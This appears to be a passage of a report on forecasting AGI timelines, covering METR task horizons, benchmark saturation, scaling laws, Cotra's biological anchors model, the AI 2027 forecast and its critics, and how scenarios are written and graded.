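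On 20 November 2026, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended work. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that call for judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

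Companies train models for coding and mathematics by letting them try many answers and rewarding the correct ones. This is harder when nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is good, as in choosing what to research next. Optimists expect skill at checkable tasks to carry over to other tasks, but sceptics doubt it. A time horizon measured almost entirely on checkable tasks can't show who is right.

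### What happens on real work

Data from inside AI companies give some indication of how well the horizons describe actual jobs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026, the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Results varied by type of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models.

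The same kind of curve can turn these figures into horizons if the tasks in the two groups are treated as about 2.8 and 5.7 hours long. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. The 80% figures are very rough, because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the data. But they match the estimate by Naam, who used more detailed data from OpenAI and adjusted it for unclear or impossible tasks. He puts the 80% horizon on real work at 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which are 1/33 and 1/41 of what people get by extrapolating METR's chart.

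A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at four months per doubling it would by itself delay the forecast by only about twenty months. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. Optimists can reply that agents became much better at long tasks over those months, and that researchers may give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

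Both sides can therefore find support in the same data. The 50% horizon is more relevant if people can easily check the work and discard the failures. The 80% horizon, or something stricter, is more relevant if the AI has to work alone. An AI with an 80% chance of success on each task would complete ten in a row only 11% of the time. People also fail, but METR leaves failed human attempts out of its task lengths. When ErnestScribbler accounted for them, AI horizons rose by 28–47%.

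### Tests that wear out

Ordinary benchmarks, which report the share of questions an AI gets right, have a more obvious limit, since no score can exceed 100%. Sarma and colleagues give the example of MMLU, the set of exam questions that appeared in the Persuasion Tournament. GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020, compared with about 90% for experts. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and many later models clustered in the high 80s. After that, researchers could no longer use the test to tell which model was better or how fast AI was improving.

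Their own 2026 report shows how quickly this happens. It lists FrontierMath among the tests on which AI remained well below expert level, only months before the 94% score that Todd reports.

Goodhart's law is the observation that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. AI companies want high benchmark scores, and they can get them in ways that don't make a model more capable. For instance, test questions can end up in the training data. Researchers hid one of the answer options in MMLU questions and found that GPT-4 reproduced the missing option 57% of the time, which suggests it may have seen the test before. Meta tuned a version of Llama 4 for conversational style and submitted it to a popular leaderboard, but the version it released to the public was substantially different.

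Moore's law was also a target, but it remained a useful indicator because a company can't fake a chip with twice as many transistors. An indicator of AGI is more trustworthy if the easiest way to score higher on it is to build a more capable AI. One advantage of keeping test questions secret, or of writing new ones every month, as Sarma and colleagues recommend, is that it's harder to raise scores by training an AI on the questions.

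### What scaling laws predict

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, and its *loss* measures how badly it does so. In scaling laws, loss falls smoothly as companies use more computing power, C. A common form is

loss = L₀ + a / C^b

where L₀ is the part that no amount of computing can remove, and a and b are constants estimated from smaller models. If b were 0.05, ten times as much computing would remove about 11% of the rest. Engineers can use such a formula to predict the loss of a model before they train it.

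The formula doesn't predict what the model will be able to do at that loss. Suppose an AI has to get all twenty steps of a task right. If its accuracy on each step rises from 80% to 90%, its success rate on the whole task rises from 1% to 12%. At 95% accuracy it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99%, 82%. Steady improvement on each step looks like a sudden new ability to anyone who sees only whole tasks. To predict when the ability will appear, a forecaster would have to know how many steps the task has and how accuracy depends on loss, and usually nobody does.

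In November 2026, OpenAI published the perplexity of its main models over several years, which carries the same information as their loss. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies use the measure to compare models and agree on safety standards. However, thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss despite being nearly three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from reasoning models and from further training after the text-prediction stage, so a forecast based on loss alone would have missed it. Loss has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3.

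Someone who had extended the loss curve in 2023 would therefore have been wrong about why AI improved over the next three years, even if they had correctly predicted that it would. Yudkowsky commented on the graph that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Losses also aren't strictly comparable between models that divide text into pieces differently, and OpenAI concedes that it tested its models on only a small amount of unseen text.

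### Ranking the signals

Sarma and colleagues rate the signals that people most often cite when they argue about AGI's date.

| Signal | Robustness | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of computing power | High | Necessary for capability but not sufficient |
| Capital investment | High | Investors can be irrational |
| Forecasts moving earlier | High | Definitions vary and the forecasters aren't a representative group |
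| Scaling laws continuing to hold | Medium | May break if methods or tests change |
| Specific dates for AGI | Low | No track record, and very sensitive to assumptions |
| Forecasts of economic effects | Low | Experts disagree, and nobody knows how fast adoption will be |

"Robustness" here means how consistent and independent a signal is, not how well it predicts AGI. The signals with high ratings are mostly the least informative about AGI itself. For example, we can be fairly sure how much companies are spending on data centres, but we can't infer from that how much AGI will cost.

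The high rating for forecasts moving earlier is also too generous. Sarma and colleagues give it because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all moved in the same direction. But the people behind these methods read the same news and often one another's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and can make the same mistakes.

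They consider the use of AI in AI research the most relevant early sign of rapid gains, but it is hard for outsiders to observe. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed attempt so far, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5–2.8), and that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Anthropic's employees said its best internal model made them about twelve times as productive on average, far more than the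 estimated 1.9-fold speedup in model progress, so self-reports are evidently a poor substitute for measuring progress.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, observes that if this acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, though she calls the extrapolation naive. It shows how heavily forecasts depend on whether AI progress stays exponential or its growth rate keeps rising, and one year of faster progress at one company is too little evidence to tell which.

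### From an indicator to AGI

Chess ratings worked as an indicator of when a program would beat Kasparov because he was rated on the same scale, and a program with a higher rating could be expected to win. No task horizon corresponds to AGI in that way. An AI might do most mental work with a horizon well below 2,000 hours, since few jobs include a single task that takes a working year. But an AI with a 2,000-hour horizon in software would still fall short of AGI if it failed half the time and couldn't judge which research was worth doing.

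METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Other subjects it has examined show similar exponential growth from different starting points. If AI's horizon for some kind of work is a hundredth of its horizon for software but growing equally fast, it will reach software's current level after 6.6 doublings, which takes 2.2 years at four months each and 3.8 years at 210 days. If it is growing more slowly, the gap will widen, and the software trend is almost no help in predicting when AI will be able to do that work.

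People who claim that AGI is near therefore need evidence about the work AI does worst. Their case would be considerably stronger if METR's staff began to find some of the tests that AI designs useful, or if the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real research doubled every few months for two years. Another rise in scores on coding problems would help much less, because sceptics already expect it too. Sarma and colleagues suggest that people who expect AGI to take a long time should reconsider if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research.

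## Models that compute a date, and what moves it

A trend line gives a date for AGI only if someone also says what level the line has to reach. People who build forecasting models estimate what AGI would require and how fast the world is getting there, then calculate when the requirement will be met. A reader who disagrees with an assumption can change it and recalculate, which often moves the date by decades.

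### Biological anchors

The best-known model of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, written for Open Philanthropy in 2020. It forecasts transformative AI, which she defined as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever it was profitable. That would mean growth of 20–30% a year, compared with 2–3% today. *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky's summary of the method, defines it more loosely as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. Both definitions concern effects, so AGI might exist without meeting either.

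Cotra started by adapting Joe Carlsmith's estimate of how much computing power would match a human brain, and used it to work out how large an AI would have to be.

Next Cotra estimated the computing needed for training, in which an AI attempts a task, is scored on the result, adjusts and tries again. The amount depends on the size of the AI, the number of attempts and the length of each one. An AI that works for an hour before it is scored needs 3,600 times as much computing per attempt as one scored after a second. Nobody knew what length was right, so she made separate estimates for short, medium and long attempts. She added three more guesses, based on a human childhood, the human genome and the whole of animal evolution. For evolution she counted only nematode worms, because they are so numerous that all other animals hardly change the total.

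She then projected how much computing a developer could afford, from the price of chips and the amount companies would spend on one training run. Better algorithms get the same result from less computing, so she allowed for those too. The product of all three is often called effective compute. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ calculations to train. If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, an AI that needs R calculations becomes affordable after

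years = log(R / 10²³) / log(g)

The table applies this formula to Cotra's middle estimate for each version. Her inputs imply growth of roughly 3.6 times a year, while later measurements show 10.7 times.

| What training has to match | Calculations needed with 2020 methods | Years after 2020, growth of 3.6 | Years after 2020, growth of 10.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human childhood, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 9 | 5 |
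| A brain-sized AI, short attempts | 10³¹ | 14 | 8 |
| An AI with as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 19 | 10 |
| A brain-sized AI, medium attempts | 3 × 10³⁴ | 21 | 11 |
| A brain-sized AI, long attempts | 10³⁸ | 27 | 15 |
| All animal brains in history | 10⁴¹ | 32 | 17 |

These waits are shorter than Cotra's own because she expected spending to slow down eventually and limited how much algorithms could improve. A tenfold error in the computing required moves the date by less than two years, whereas the faster growth rate nearly halves every wait.

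According to Epoch AI, Cotra spread 90% of the weight over these versions and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives the result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra also published a cautious set of inputs, with a median of 2090, and an aggressive set, with a median of 2040. The chance of transformative AI by 2036 was 2% with the cautious inputs, 18% with her best guesses and 45% with the aggressive inputs.

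In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median for transformative AI to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, come to think that training on short attempts might be enough to reach it, and seen AI improve faster than she expected.

### One wrong input

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reviews each input to Cotra's model, using a report card that John Crox published in 2025. Cotra forecast spending and the price of computing well. In 2020 she projected that training runs would cost a billion dollars by 2025. Superforecasters who answered a similar question in 2022 expected the largest run to cost $35 million in 2024 and $100 million in 2030. GPT-4 had already passed $100 million by 2023.

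Her large error was to underestimate how fast algorithms would improve. She relied mainly on the OpenAI finding, which Davidson also used, that the computing needed for an image-recognition test halved every 16 months. She suspected that progress on such a narrow, well-defined test was unusually fast, so she assumed a halving every two to three and a half years, or about 30% improvement a year. The real figure for leading AI models was about 200% a year, or a halving every seven or eight months. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already made most of the possible gains, and hard ones. Image recognition was an easy task, so she should have assumed faster progress than the test showed.

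Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other component. The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed this out at the time while arguing that an elaborate model could depend on one or two rough guesses. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research objected that she had entered growth rates as single numbers, which made the final range too narrow. If she had given each rate a range, the model would have put more weight on early dates, and she might have seen which rate needed more research.

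Crox put the measured growth rates into a later version of the model, described below, and its median moved from 2043 to 2030. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* is too generous in treating this as good news for forecasting. It argues that correcting a single input would have given, in 2020, a date that many people now find plausible. But AGI hasn't arrived, so 2030 agrees only with other people's forecasts, and some of those people learned to think about the subject from Cotra's report. It is also easy to identify the decisive input in hindsight. The spending forecast is more impressive, because it has been checked against actual spending.

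### A bound or a best guess?

Yudkowsky attacked this approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). The roboticist Hans Moravec had also used the brain's computing power to make a forecast, predicting in 1988 that human-level machines would arrive between 2010 and 2020. Yudkowsky thought Cotra was repeating Moravec's mistake. He argued that a machine built on different principles uses computing differently, so the amount a brain needs is a poor guide to the amount AGI needs. He expected her figures to be "wildly inapplicable" to whatever method first succeeds, and guessed that a scaled-up GPT-3 would level off not far beyond GPT-3's abilities. He also cited Platt's law, a half-serious rule that every AI forecast puts success thirty years away, as Cotra's median did.

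Karnofsky (2021), in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, answered that the calculation shows when one very wasteful route to AGI becomes affordable, and doesn't depend on AGI being built that way. By then, he argued, somebody will probably have succeeded by that route or a cheaper one, so the date is a soft upper limit. He also said that a line fitted to past forecasts wouldn't follow Platt's law closely, and that people who had read the same report had median estimates ranging from under 15 years to his own 40.

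In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at at least 10% by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100. He had little sympathy with anyone who put the 2036 figure above 50%. He agreed that the biological anchors model leaves out things that obviously matter, such as whether anyone can find the right training data.

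Karnofsky's reply works for half of these claims. If a wasteful route becomes affordable by 2060, that is a reason not to put the chance of success by then very low, but it doesn't justify keeping the chance by 2036 below 50%, since a cheaper route could appear at any time. He based that limit on a separate judgement that every story of early success needed several uncertain things to go right. In a passage he quotes, Cotra also calls her result a rough central estimate, because she thought the reasons it might be too early or too late roughly balanced. Readers were therefore right to take 2050 as her best guess.

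Yudkowsky so far seems to have been right that Cotra's date was too late, since many forecasters now expect AGI well before 2050. But the progress came from larger training runs and better algorithms, as in her model, rather than from the new kind of AI that he thought would make her figures irrelevant. That progress also continued after GPT-4.

### Did the estimate mislead people?

In December 2025 Yudkowsky reopened the argument and broadened it, saying that Open Philanthropy and its allies had used bad reasoning to reach late dates for AGI and low odds of disaster, had promoted both, and had let those estimates determine funding. He named Cotra's report as an example and asked people to contradict him.

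Defenders of the foundation said that many of its staff had expected AGI within thirty years, and that most of its spending on AI safety was aimed at earlier and more dangerous outcomes than the ones Yudkowsky described. They also said that Cotra's 2050 median made most readers in 2020 expect AGI sooner than they had before, since even sympathetic people thought it might not come this century. Yudkowsky answered that saying "I don't know" would have been better than publishing something wrong. His critics pointed out that in 2017 he had made an even-odds bet that AI would kill everyone by 2030. If AGI arrives in the late 2040s, Cotra's date will have been closer than his.

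This exchange consists mostly of recollections, so it can't show how much the report changed what people believed. The report clearly influenced Karnofsky, who wrote in 2021 that the method was the largest input into his dates apart from his trust in other people.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, defended the report. Around the time it came out, he had replaced the inputs he disagreed with in Cotra's spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky took this as proof that the method was worthless. If the same spreadsheet can give 2030 as easily as 2050, he said, people start from a hunch and then look for inputs that produce it. Kokotajlo replied that using the spreadsheet had changed his hunch, though he agreed that people often fit models to their intuitions and said he did too.

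Yudkowsky's objection is a good one against anyone who presents the output as a measurement, but it is weaker against using the spreadsheet to locate a disagreement. Two people who say only "2030" and "2050" have nothing to check until 2030. Cotra and Kokotajlo could see that they differed mainly about how much computing was needed and how quickly that amount would fall, and researchers could later measure the rate of decline.

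### When AI speeds up AI research

Cotra assumed that people would keep doing the research. In 2023 Tom Davidson, who had earlier worked out the base rates, added a feedback loop. As AI improves, it takes over more research tasks. Chips and algorithms then improve faster, which improves AI further. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that the loop moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

A simplified example shows why the loop can be weak for a long time and then very strong. Suppose AI does some share of research tasks instantly, and people take as long as before on the rest. When AI does half the tasks, research goes twice as fast. At 90% it goes ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. Automating the last few tasks adds more speed than automating all the others, and nobody has yet seen an AI do those last few.

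Davidson's main subject was "takeoff", the time AI takes to go from human level to far beyond it. Sarma and colleagues report that in his model, under a wide range of assumptions, AI went from speeding up research slightly to replacing researchers within a few years. They think the model is most useful for showing that disagreements about takeoff are mostly about how fast AI will automate research. They add that modest changes in the biological estimates can move Cotra's dates by decades, and that nobody has systematically replicated either model or tried hard to find where it fails.

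### Doublings that keep getting shorter

An outsider did look for flaws in the next influential model, which came with *AI 2027*, a story published in April 2025 in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. In the model, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic forecast when a "superhuman coder" would exist, meaning an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply.

The simpler of their two methods extrapolates METR's task horizon at an 80% success rate, which was 15 minutes in early 2025. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of a month and a half, and Lifland thought ten years. They expected the first doubling to take about four and a half months. Both gave roughly a 40% chance that later doublings would take equally long and a 40% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before.

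The second possibility has a surprising consequence. If the first doubling takes time T and each later one is shorter by a fraction a, then n doublings take

T + T(1 − a) + T(1 − a)² + … = T × (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ) / a

As n grows, (1 − a)ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches T/a, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. The table shows the waits when the first doubling takes four months and a year has 2,000 working hours.

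| Each doubling is shorter by | 15 minutes to 1.5 months (10 doublings) | 15 minutes to 10 years (16.3 doublings) | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 months | 65 months | Never |
| 5% | 32 months | 45 months | 80 months |
| 10% | 26 months | 33 months | 40 months |

The disagreement between Jurkovic and Lifland about the threshold moves the date by 25 months if every doubling takes the same time, but by only seven if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. That percentage nearly determines the date by itself, yet the original version of the model fixed it at 10% instead of giving it a range.

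A year of data isn't enough to determine the fraction either. If the first doubling takes four months, four doublings take 16 months at a steady pace, 14.8 months if each is 5% shorter than the last, and 13.8 months if each is 10% shorter. The horizon grew from 15 minutes to four hours, or four doublings, in a little over a year, between early 2025 and the spring of 2026. That fits both a first doubling of four months with 10% shrinkage and steady doublings of about three and a half months. Under the formula, only the first case leads to an infinite horizon, in 2028.

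### What a physicist found in the code

In June 2025 a pseudonymous computational physicist published a long critique of the forecast and its code. He objected most to the assumption that each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the last. A reader had changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026. A curve that depends so little on its starting point needs strong evidence, and he found very little.

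Lifland and Jurkovic had argued that going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one day to two. That may be true of people, but the physicist doubted it was true of AI, which learns from examples and has far fewer examples of long projects. Another of their arguments was that companies now release models sooner after training them. He showed that earlier releases would make recent progress look faster than it was, which counted against their case, and Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

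Both types of curve included an adjustment for AI speeding up research, so even the "steady" one accelerated. He also ran the model back to 2022, and the adjustment implied that AI progress had become 66% faster since then. Jurkovic's own estimate of the speedup from AI tools was 3–30%.

Lifland and Jurkovic preferred their second method, which starts from the date when AI will match the best human on a set of research engineering problems. In their write-up, they fitted a curve to past scores on these problems, but the code didn't use it. Each forecaster entered a date instead, and Lifland said the curve had informed his. The physicist at first accused them of leaving the entered dates out of the write-up. He apologised after finding them in a table, but still thought most readers would believe that the curve fed into the result. Lifland also confirmed that a graph the team had circulated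 as the forecast of *AI 2027* didn't come from the model.

The past data restrict the answer very little, which is a more serious problem than any of these errors. The physicist fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's results. They matched the past almost equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. He then drew six curves, each with a plausible story behind it. Depending on the curve, the superhuman coder would arrive in anywhere from less than a year to ten years, or never. On the two steepest, AI would pass Jurkovic's threshold of a month and a half by the middle of 2026. The horizon measured that spring was only four hours, so those two can be set aside, but the other four are still possible.

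Lifland and Kokotajlo paid the physicist a $500 reward for finding mistakes and promised corrections. They kept their main conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, called their forecast the best available, and challenged critics to produce a better one. The physicist had already written in his critique that he would not propose a model of his own, because it would probably also be very shaky. His position is consistent, since he can show that a curve has weak support without knowing the right one, and even the best available forecast may not be good enough to rely on.

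### Later, then earlier

Lifland adjusted the model's output when making his own forecasts. In April 2025, the model's two versions gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, but his own median was 2030 because he allowed for mistakes and omissions in the model. For AGI, he used a demanding standard that Sarma and colleagues define as matching or exceeding the best human professionals at virtually all mental tasks. His median for AGI was 2032 in December 2024, 2031 in April 2025 and 2033 in July 2025, after corrections to the model.

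A revised version, posted on the website in June, gave a range for the fraction by which each doubling time shrinks and moved the favoured method's median for a superhuman coder to 2030. It also raised the chance that doubling times would start to shrink at some point to about 90%. The physicist found this hard to justify, since the shrinking could now begin later, without support from recent data.

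In December 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and two colleagues published a rebuilt model. Its first milestone is an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model now uses task horizons to help estimate how much effective compute this milestone requires, which makes it more like Cotra's.

During 2026 the dates moved earlier again. The team called the change in its midyear update slight, and said that better modelling and evidence had made it somewhat more confident. By November, Lifland and his colleagues were forecasting 2027 for an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers. That milestone isn't identical to the one Lifland had forecast for 2033, but his forecast had probably moved about five years earlier in sixteen months, whereas correcting the model had moved it two years later.

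### Is this the butterfly effect?

A model's sensitivity to its inputs is different from sensitivity to initial conditions, so these swings don't prove that AI's future is too sensitive to small things for anyone to predict, as sceptics can argue. In a chaotic system, a forecaster may know the rules perfectly and still fail, because a tiny error about the present keeps growing. Cotra's forecast was probably far too late because she had one of the rules wrong, the rate at which algorithms improve, which researchers have since measured.

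In these models, as in any extension of METR's trend, an error in the present level matters much less than an error in the growth rate. If each doubling takes less time than the last, the starting level has no effect on when the horizon becomes infinite, which is why the nanosecond test gave an odd result. Collecting more data can reduce an error in the growth rate, whereas better measurement extends a forecast of a chaotic system only a little.

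This doesn't show that AI development is free of chaos. The models are smooth by construction and leave out company quarrels and lucky hunches, so nobody could find a butterfly effect in them. Accidents may still affect their results through the inputs. The price of chips in 2030 depends partly on whether there is a war over Taiwan, and spending depends on decisions that investors haven't made yet, so no measurement today can settle either one.

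If the swings come mostly from ignorance, forecasts should settle down as evidence arrives. They haven't yet, since Lifland's latest revision was his largest. One of the modellers said another year of data should, on average, narrow their range. He added that the range could widen if the evidence pointed to later dates, because computing power and the number of researchers will grow more slowly by then, which spreads the possible dates further apart.

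Cotra's record is more encouraging than that. Of all her inputs, spending was the most subject to chance, because it depended on a few executives and investors and on whether products that didn't exist yet would sell. She still forecast it well five years ahead. Her date was thrown off by a technical trend that she could have studied more closely in 2020.

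## Scenarios and how one of them has fared

Models like Cotra's estimate when AGI will arrive but don't describe how companies and governments would behave on the way there. A scenario describes in detail one way events could go, including who builds AGI, who tries to steal it and how the president reacts. People write scenarios to prepare for a possible future, whether or not they expect it. Unlike a forecast, which might give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, a scenario usually has no probability attached.

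Herman Kahn, later a co-author of *The Year 2000*, developed the scenario method at RAND in the 1950s. He wrote out how a nuclear war might start, escalate and end, because he thought officials who refused to imagine one would plan badly for it. In the early 1970s Pierre Wack adapted the method for the oil company Shell. In *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead* (1985), he recalls giving Shell's managers stories in which the oil-producing countries held back supply and the price jumped. The price roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74, and Shell's planners believe the company reacted faster than its rivals because its managers had already thought about such a jump. They may be right, but the evidence is their own account of one success at one company.

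Wack wanted managers to separate what was already bound to happen from what was still open. When heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, towns downstream are sure to flood within days. In AI, a nearly finished data centre is like rain that has already fallen, but how governments will react to the models run there is still open.

### Ten likely steps

Suppose a story has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of happening. If the steps are independent, the chance that all ten happen is

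0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%

A reader who finds every step likely may therefore finish the story believing it, although the whole has about one chance in nine.

Adding a detail to a story often makes it seem more likely, though it can never actually raise the probability. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) with 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The first group's average answer was 0.14% and the second's was 0.47%. The second event can't happen without the first, but its average estimate was more than three times as high, presumably because the invasion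 provided a reason for suspending relations.

Multiplying the probabilities of a scenario's steps as if they were independent can also make the scenario look too unlikely, because each step often makes the next one more likely. A critic has to multiply conditional probabilities instead, using the chance of each step given that all the earlier ones have happened. If the first of ten steps has an 80% chance and each of the other nine has a conditional probability of 95%, the whole scenario has about a 50% chance.

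Experiments on whether scenarios improve people's judgement have had mixed results. In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), Paul Schoemaker found that people who worked through several scenarios gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities, which is usually an improvement because most people's ranges are too narrow. But when Tetlock, in *Expert Political Judgment*, asked experts to imagine in detail how various futures might come about, they raised so many of their probabilities that the totals came to more than 100%. The experts who drew on many ideas, normally the better forecasters, made this mistake more than the others.

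Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues tested how scenarios affect transport planners in *Effect of scenario planning on field experts' judgment of long-range investment decisions* (2015). Scenarios didn't consistently raise or lower the planners' confidence, but the planners tended to move towards more flexible options after reading them. They also liked an investment more after reading a scenario in which it was useful, and less after one in which it wasn't. Someone who reads a single scenario is therefore likely to favour whatever would be useful in it.

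Defenders of the method reply that a scenario doesn't have to be probable to be worth preparing for. A hospital might rehearse for a flood that strikes when half its staff are ill. It will probably never face that exact combination, but the backup generator it tests will help in other emergencies. Preparation costs money, however, and people can invent far more disasters than anyone can prepare for, so someone still has to judge which kinds of event are likely enough to prepare for.

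### What AI 2027 predicted

*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander, is unusual among scenarios in its stated goal of predictive accuracy. The team wrote it one period at a time, scrapped the result and wrote it again, using about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people. They considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were later.

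Filan (2026), in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, asked Lifland in what sense the story was likely. Lifland answered that the team had tried to get the most important points right and then filled in details they knew were individually improbable. For example, they had to pick a specific goal for the AIs in the story, and he recalled giving that goal a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%.

Lifland also explained why a scenario shouldn't just contain the most likely event at each point. Suppose something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the most likely event will leave it out of all 24 months of a two-year story, but the chance of it happening at least once in that time is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. He thinks the team probably included too few extraordinary events.

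In the story, AI agents in 2025 are impressive but unreliable, and coding agents begin to change programmers' work. A fictional American company called OpenBrain builds the world's largest data centres and concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. By early 2026 its algorithms are improving 50% faster than they would without AI. In mid-2026 China begins to nationalise its AI research. By the end of the year the job market for junior programmers is in turmoil, and 10,000 people join a protest against AI in Washington.

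The team has since compared many of its predictions with events.

| Prediction | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading American company's advantage over its American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
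| China's distance behind the best American models, mid-2026 | About 6 months | About 7 months |
| China merges its AI projects, from mid-2026 | Yes | No sign of it by August 2026 |

### How to grade a story

Lifland (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated that the quantities the team could measure had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace. For a single prediction, the idea is roughly

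pace = time taken in the scenario / time taken in reality

OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the team published the scenario in April 2025. In the story, the leading company reaches $500 billion two months later. OpenAI took six months, which is 33% of the predicted pace. In a comment on a review at Second Thoughts, Lifland gave the team's own figure as 44%, so its calculation must differ in some detail. The team also expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to rise 13 points by mid-2025. It rose 2.5, which is 19% of the predicted pace if the predicted rise was steady.

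The overall figure depends on how one averages. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, where growth was mostly on pace. If those seven scored 100% and the other eight, two in each of four other categories, scored 55%, the average would be 76% over all 15 predictions but 64% over the five categories. Lifland's real results show a similar gap, with a mean of 75% over individual predictions and 58–66% over categories. He reasonably prefers the lower, less flattering figures because he thinks computing power shouldn't count for so much.

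If progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's events would take about one and a half times as long. The period from fully automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario puts in 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland moved it later, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because he expects growth in computing power and research staff to slow.

In August 2026 the team's organisation, the AI Futures Project, raised its estimate to 70–90%, and Kokotajlo used 75% in his own forecast. But the team had also changed which predictions it counted. It dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the poor result on SWE-bench Verified, so part of the increase may come from removing a failure. It also dropped predictions about computing power for late 2025, which had mostly been accurate, and this would tend to lower the estimate. The higher estimate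 alone therefore doesn't show that AI sped up.

Revenue has grown faster than in the scenario, where the leading company reaches $55 billion in annualised revenue in 2026. Reuters, citing one source, reported in August that Anthropic had topped $65 billion by the end of July. Valuations have lagged behind the scenario, which puts the leading company at $2.5 trillion in 2026. OpenAI was seeking investment at about $1.4 trillion in September, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Reuters.

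### Marking one's own work

Kokotajlo's team deserves credit for making predictions that people can check and for publishing its grades in a spreadsheet. But even honest people can be generous when they grade their own predictions. The State of AI Report team also grades itself, and it recorded two hits, five partial hits and three misses for its 2025 list. Its success rate is 20% if partial hits count as misses and 70% if they count as hits.

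Choices like this affected the grades for *AI 2027* too. METR's 80% task horizon grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the team's 2025 timelines model, but at only 66% of the pace in the team's published graph, which contained an error. In the August update, the team did worst on its prediction about how important the public considers AI, because the survey it had chosen showed no increase. The team now wonders whether it picked the wrong measure, since AI does seem more prominent than a year ago. That may well be right, but people are more likely to question a measure when the result goes against them.

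Some predictions were also easy. Lifland notes that a long passage about how companies train models was already true when the team published it.

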